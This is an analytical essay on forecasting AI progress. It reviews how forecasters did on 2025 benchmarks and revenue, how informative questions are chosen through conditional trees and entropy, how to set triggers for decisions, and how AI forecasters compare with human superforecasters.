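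### When a forecast changes what it describes

Publishing a scenario can affect what happens, because the people it describes can read it. Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society, raises this objection to *AI 2027* in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. She argues that famous forecasters who publish a polished story can make the outcome seem inevitable and discourage people from trying to change it. A prediction can also help make itself true. If investors expect a technology to win, they put money into it, which helps it win.

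*AI 2027* says that it isn't meant to be a self-fulfilling prophecy and that its writers hope the events don't happen. According to Huang, Kokotajlo also replied that he didn't expect the story to have much influence. He thought people would understand policy proposals better once they knew where AI was heading by default. Huang would have preferred the proposals to be published alongside the story, and thinks Kokotajlo underrates his influence. Kokotajlo's group published a plan, *AI 2040*, the following year.

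A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used their forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 to argue for pausing or slowing the most advanced AI development. If the forecast persuades governments to do this, AI may not reach that level in 2027.

How much a forecast affects the outcome depends on what it predicts. People who bet on the last papal election couldn't change the result. A prediction about a model's score on a fixed test probably has little effect either, unless a company trains for that test because of it. Investment, public attention and government policy are much easier to influence, and they play large parts in scenarios. It's hard to say how much *AI 2027* changed events, because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2025 without it.

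Huang also finds the story hard to evaluate, because readers can't tell which details the authors would defend. If an event doesn't happen on time, the authors can say the general direction was right. Their published grades partly address this, since they include clear misses, such as the prediction about China's plans. But the authors chose which predictions to keep, how to average them and what counted as being on track. It would be better for scenario writers to mark, at publication, which claims they want judged, and to let someone else grade them.

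### Questions, trends and scenarios compared

Forecasters can combine methods. The early part of *AI 2027* is based largely on trends, and anyone can turn its dated claims into separate forecasting questions. The methods differ in the errors they tend to produce and in how easy their forecasts are to score.

| Method | What it can get wrong | How people score it | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
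| Separate questions | Wording that misses what matters; how one answer depends on another | By comparing stated probabilities with outcomes, over many questions | Checking calibration; decisions that depend on one event |
| Trends | The choice of series, axis or curve; a cause that stops | By the size of the error at each new measurement | Estimating how fast something will change when people already measure it |
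| Scenarios | The order of events and their causes; many small details | By grading each dated claim and checking the causes, with no agreed way to combine the results | Finding new questions; checking that forecasts fit together; practising decisions |

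## What makes a forecast of the next year or two useful

The main advantage of a forecast of next year over a forecast of 2040 is that people soon find out whether it was right. Enough short-range AI forecasts have now passed their target dates that we can compare how well people predict test scores, revenue and public opinion. But people can predict something correctly and still learn nothing that affects their beliefs or plans.

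### How forecasters did on 2025

The AI Digest survey covers several levels of description. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Epoch AI reports that 73% of the 421 respondents said they had professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

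| What people forecast | Value given in the survey | Median forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research; experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
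| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. The best score jumped from 2% to about 24% when OpenAI announced o3. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% too low and the median afterwards was about 10% too high, so the combined figure matched the result almost exactly. The OSWorld result is also hard to interpret, because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

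On Cybench, some respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. On SWE-Bench Verified, respondents expected companies to work hard on a test they often put first in their announcements. They were right, but their forecasts were still too high. Epoch AI couldn't find a good explanation for this, since 87% of the problems had each been solved by at least one model.

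The revenue forecast was too low because of two errors of similar size. The first was an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the outdated figure, and the same growth applied to the December total would have given about $22 billion. The rest of the miss came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold.

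Respondents expected public concern to more than quadruple, but it rose by only about half. Some predicted that job losses and worries about safety would suddenly get everyone's attention. Many others probably just picked a small round number.

Epoch AI concludes that forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks and less reliable on real-world effects. That conclusion partly depends on the scale, because a percentage can't go above 100, which limits how large a miss can look. Measured by the odds of a right answer, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.8 on Cybench, 1.8 on OSWorld and 1.7 on SWE-Bench Verified. The revenue forecast was off by a factor of 1.9. Only the forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were clearly better than that, and the accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast was partly luck.

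Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer. About 87% of the ranges for SWE-Bench Verified contained it, but only 58% of those for revenue did. One question can't show whether a group is well calibrated, because all the ranges are checked against the same outcome. Across the seven questions the average was 77%, close to 80%, though seven outcomes are still very few.

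### Other short-range records

Forecasters did much worse in earlier contests. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, had skilled forecasters predict the best AI scores on several benchmarks. They expected about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022, and 52% by June 2025. A Google model scored 50% in June 2022, so nearly four years of expected progress happened in one. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, they expected 57% and the result was 67.5%. Forecasts for June 2023 were closer, though the superforecasters again underestimated the scores on both tests.

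A tournament in 2022 had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasers get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how the tournament's 169 experts and superforecasters did on the first 38 questions to resolve. On MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY, AI reached scores that superforecasters had given a 7% to 20% chance and experts a 21% to 44% chance. For a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting green hydrogen to be cheaper and far more carbon to be captured than was the case.

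The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 to follow the same people's forecasts over time, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In spring 2026 it asked how long METR's best 80% time horizon, then 1.5 hours, would be by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the increase that both groups forecast had happened with more than seven months of the year left.

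The same experts gave a median date of 2030 for an 80% horizon of eight hours, while superforecasters said 2028. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from Mythos Preview's result, it would reach eight hours in about five months.

Forecasters have also underestimated rarer events. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. A proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, came out in November. Overall, these records suggest that someone with no special knowledge of AI should shift the typical superforecaster's near-term forecast towards faster progress, but they don't show by how much. Even the AI Digest respondents, who expected fast progress from the start, were too low on five of the seven questions,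 though only slightly on two of those.

### Accurate forecasts that change nobody's mind

People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025 than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected HLMI later did slightly better, by a margin that chance could easily explain (p = 0.39).

People who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who at the time expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. A large part of their disagreement was about whether benchmarks track progress towards high-level machine intelligence. Someone who thinks that high scores would still leave most of the work towards AGI undone can predict very high scores and still expect AGI to be a long way off.

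The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that respondents got benchmarks about right and had a median date of 2030 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Their accuracy would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for 2030, but it supports later dates equally, because people with later dates did just as well on the same questions.

We can calculate how much a result should change someone's mind. Suppose that two views, *A* and *B*, are equally likely to be right, and that they give some outcome *E* different probabilities. If *E* happens, the new probability of *A* is

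$$P(A \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid A) + P(E \mid B)}$$

If views *A* and *B* start out equally likely, and an outcome has a 90% chance under *A* and an 85% chance under *B*, seeing it raises confidence in *A* from 50% to 51%. If another outcome has a 60% chance under *A* and a 20% chance under *B*, seeing that one instead raises confidence in *A* to 75%. Only the second outcome helps much in judging which view is right, even though the first was more likely under both.

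Confidence in *A* also changes if the outcome doesn't happen. In the first case it falls to 40%, a larger change, but this happens only one time in eight. In the second case it falls to 33%. To compare the two questions fairly, we need to average over both answers.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, do this with entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50% and zero when someone is sure:

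$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

They measure the share of a person's uncertainty about the big question that learning the answer to the small one would remove on average. They take the person's present uncertainty about the big question, subtract the average uncertainty that would remain after learning the small question's answer, and divide by the present uncertainty. The share is 0.4% for the question with probabilities of 90% and 85%, and 12.5%, about 30 times as much, for the one with 60% and 20%.

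A forecaster who wanted to look accurate would still choose the first question. Someone who finds both views equally likely should forecast 87.5% for the first question and 40% for the second, which gives expected Brier scores of about 0.11 and 0.24 (lower is better). A contest that rewards only accuracy therefore gives question writers no reason to prefer the second kind, and a website could fill up with clear, accurately forecast questions whose answers change nobody's mind.

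### Tests of a useful forecast

A useful near-term question separates rival views, and for someone with a decision to make, the answer must also be able to change that decision. Suppose a government could spend $3 billion preparing for automated AI research. The preparation would prevent $5 billion of damage if view *A* is right and none if view *B* is, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of *A* is above 60%. At 50% the government should hold off, but a "yes" on the near-term question would raise the chance to 75% and justify the spending. If the chance of a "yes" is about 40%, knowing the answer in advance would be worth about $300 million on average.

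If the same preparations would prevent $12 billion of damage, they'd be worthwhile whenever the chance of that damage was above 25%. The chance is higher than that whether the answer is "yes" (75%) or "no" (33%), so the government should go ahead either way and doesn't need to ask the question. Whether an informative question is useful to an official therefore depends on the costs that official faces.

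A question should also resolve in time for the decision it is meant to inform. An answer in December 2027 can't help with a budget due in June. This applies mainly to indicators, which become useful when their answers are known. If a question is directly about an outcome that matters, such as whether criminals will steal a leading model next year, today's probability is already useful.

Finally, a useful question should be hard to game. A company can train a model on problems like those in a benchmark, and a forecaster can profit when the resolution criteria differ from what everyone thought the question meant. The risk grows once the answer has consequences. Companies now have a reason to push their models' benchmark scores up, but if regulation depended on a score, they would have a reason to keep it down.

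### Four questions for the end of 2027

Suppose the fast view is that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2029, and the slow view is that they'll need at least a decade longer. The table shows invented but plausible probabilities under each view for four events happening by the end of 2027, and we start out equally confident in both views.

| Event | Fast view | Slow view | Chance of fast view after "yes" | After "no" | Uncertainty removed |
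|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model scores 95% on SWE-Bench Pro | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% | 2% |
| METR reports a 50% time horizon of 160 hours | 80% | 50% | 62% | 29% | 7% |
| The leading AI company's revenue is five times what it was a year earlier | 50% | 25% | 67% | 40% | 5% |
| An outside group finds a leading company's models improving three times as fast as in 2024 and 2025 | 60% | 15% | 80% | 32% | 16% |

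The benchmark question would resolve quickly and cheaply, but "yes" is the likely answer under both views, and a company can train its model for the test. The question would be more useful to someone choosing a coding model than to someone preparing for automated research. With a threshold of 60%, a "yes" wouldn't change the government's decision.

The task-length question is better, and a higher threshold would improve it further. By the end of 2027, the horizon would be about 520 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months and about 150 hours if it doubles every seven. A threshold of 160 hours is close to the slower projection, so AI could pass it at either pace. A threshold of about 280 hours is midway between the two projections on a logarithmic scale. If the probability of passing it is 65% under the fast view and 20% under the slow view, the question removes 16% of the uncertainty about which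 view is right, instead of 7%. However, METR would need enough tasks of that length to measure it.

If the government has to decide by the end of June 2027, it needs another threshold. The two projections for that date are about 150 hours and 80 hours, so a threshold of 110 hours would separate them.

Revenue is difficult to fake for long, because customers have to keep paying. Figures also come out regularly, though those for private companies are often leaked. But people who hold either view can explain away almost any result. Believers in the fast view can say revenue is low because the company kept its chips for research, and believers in the slow view can attribute high revenue to products that have little to do with automating research.

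The question about the pace of research is the most informative of the four original questions, but it might never be answered, because a company has to let outsiders in and then allow them to publish. If there's a 50% chance that no assessment appears, regardless of what it would have found, the question removes only 8% of the uncertainty on average, about the same as the original question about task length. But if companies tend to refuse when progress is fast, a missing assessment is also evidence of fast progress. The question should also specify the baseline period and index, so that it is harder to game.

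The four answers would overlap, because faster research would probably raise test scores and revenue too. Someone who updated on each answer as if it were independent of the others would become too confident.

### How to find informative questions

McCaslin and colleagues tried to find informative questions systematically by interviewing 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. They first asked each person for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Then they asked for an event that was at least 10% likely to happen by an earlier date, such as 2030, and that would change that estimate a lot if it happened. They repeated this for later dates, assuming each time that the earlier events had happened, which produced a branching diagram called a conditional tree.

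A writing team turned the interview answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change the probability they gave to extinction. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the questions with ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Among the questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025).

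| Question | Source | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths, and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away many people's money, votes or freedom of movement | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| OpenAI succeeds in aligning superintelligent AI | Platforms | 0.28% |
| Human-machine intelligence parity | Platforms | 0.14% |

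The last question is the Metaculus one that uses exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. A great many forecasters answered it, but these eight people would have learned almost nothing about the risk of extinction from the result. It may still be interesting for other reasons, since the platforms didn't choose their questions to warn of something else.

The most informative question resolves "yes" only after AI has killed many people, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to prevent a disaster. It also runs until 2050. The revenue question is much less dramatic, but an answer by 2030 would leave time to act on it. A ranking by information alone is therefore not enough, because it also matters whether the answer would come in time and whether it would change a decision.

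The small sample of eight superforecasters also limits the result. They spent no more than a minute on some of the estimates, and many of the numbers were very small probabilities about the distant future. The scores measure how much the forecasters expected to change their minds, not how much they did. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this when the first questions resolve in 2030.

In their interviews, experts tended to suggest dramatic but unlikely events, although asking about a less dramatic, more likely event often removes more uncertainty. A question writer can sometimes improve a question just by removing a condition that makes "yes" almost impossible.

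Some questions are more useful for settling arguments than for informing one person. To find them, McCaslin and colleagues also calculated how much two people expect an answer to reduce their disagreement. The result can be negative. For example, if one person would take an AI accident as proof of danger and the other as proof that society can cope, an accident would increase their disagreement.

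### Setting a trigger

If people set a trigger for reconsidering plans, such as Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace of progress, they don't need to agree today on when AI will reach some level, as long as they agree on what they would do when it gets close.

Sarma and colleagues want officials to plan around triggers, using evidence that suits each decision. Security measures should respond to what AI can do and whether that gives attackers an advantage over defenders. Retraining programmes can wait for changes in jobs and productivity. A single trigger for both would probably come too late for security or too early for retraining.

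The right level for a trigger depends on how long people need to respond. Suppose an agency would need six months to prepare for AI that can finish three-month projects, or about 500 hours of work. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow 3.2-fold in six months, so the agency should start preparing when time horizons reach about 160 hours. If they double every seven months, it can wait until they reach about 275 hours. A question about 160 hours could be the right one for this agency, even though it is only moderately good at distinguishing the fast view from the slow one.

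The agency also has to allow for the publisher's delays. If METR takes three months to test a model and publish the result, the agency needs nine months in total, and at the faster pace its trigger falls to about 90 hours. Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments would be too slow if AI transforms the world in the late 2020s. They recommend following several indicators continuously, including scores on private tests and researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them.

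Sarma and colleagues think the most important indicator is how much AI speeds up AI research, which companies can measure far more easily than outsiders can. But a company that reports first may help its competitors or attract regulation. The researchers therefore suggest that companies agree on common measures and start recording them now, even if they share the results only later.

### Short-run scores and long-run views

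The 2022 tournament gave no sign that people who predict next year well also predict 2040 well, so its short-range results don't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of several risks by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the most and least accurate groups differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations. Individual forecasters also failed to beat simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, on which sensible people with almost any long-run view would give similar answers.

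The AI questions did separate the two groups. Experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did, and they gave the three benchmark results 2.2 to 3.5 times the probability. If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to one. But all four came from the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, so the combined ratio is probably much closer to that of a single question. The results are still a good reason to prefer the experts on AI progress over the next few years. They are weaker evidence on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, which also depends on how people and governments respond.

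The LEAP panellists seem to treat recent progress as weak evidence about the long run. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale whose top level is an impact comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

A more informative test will come in 2030, when the tournament's question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists resolves. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The experts' forecast therefore made a "yes" nine times as likely as the superforecasters' did, while the superforecasters' forecast made a "no" only 1.09 times as likely as the experts' did. Good long-range forecasters can look no better than bad ones for many years if the two groups disagree mainly about events that both consider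 unlikely.

An official who has to act next year still needs a good forecast of next year, whether or not its author is right about 2100. But the weak correlation is a reason not to use a contest's leaderboard to decide whom to believe about the distant future, unless the contest asked questions on which the competing views differed.

### When a forecast costs $8

Skilled human forecasters are expensive, which is one reason people ask so few questions. AI forecasters are much cheaper. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes asking a FutureSearch system whether the rate of colds and other respiratory infections would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% chance after five minutes, for $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. Both AI estimates fell within the superforecaster's range, though this agreement doesn't prove that any of them is right.

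Larger comparisons show that the best systems are roughly level with top humans. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate their performance. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes a direct contest run by Metaculus, in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question, well within the range of chance. A year earlier the gap had been about 20 points.

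These contests are better evidence than tests on past events. *AI Forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the outcome often leaks into such tests, so an AI may be remembering or looking up the answer.

Cheap forecasts could remove the main obstacle to using conditional trees, which took more than 20 interviews and many hours of writing to build. Scoring a candidate question requires the probability that its answer is "yes" and the probability of the big event if it is. The probability of the big event after a "no" follows from these two and the event's overall probability, which is forecast once for all the questions. At $8 each, the 151 forecasts needed to score 75 questions would cost about $1,200. A government could screen hundreds of possible indicators and pay people to examine only the best ones. It could also repeat the forecasts every week to look for sudden changes.

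But this relies on conditional forecasts, which AI has been worse at. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers there think AI systems have improved but are still behind top superforecasters, and they are preparing a new test.

A good conditional forecast may not show what effect a policy would have. Suppose an AI forecasts that a serious accident is more likely if the government passes an AI safety law. This could be because governments tend to pass such laws when AI is already dangerous, not because the law causes accidents. A forecaster can add the other causes as conditions, but ten yes-or-no conditions create 1,024 combinations. That's far too many for people to forecast but feasible for AI, though nobody has shown that the approach works.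 The institute is trying it in the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

AI forecasters may also be weakest at forecasting AI. They shared the superforecasters' low estimate for the Millennium Problems, and asking 100 similar systems the same question wouldn't correct an error they all make. In the Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of ten. The two commercial systems gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by monitoring data centres. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* was reluctant to accept these answers because such a treaty is so unlike the events on which the systems have a record.

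How much AI forecasters will improve is a good near-term question. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will get far ahead of trained people at forecasting elections, because they think people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. People who expect superhuman AI soon think it will keep improving past the human level. The current near-tie between AI forecasters and professionals fits both views. If the trend continues, AI forecasters should be clearly ahead by summer 2027, but if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the AI forecasters' scores should level off near those of the professionals.
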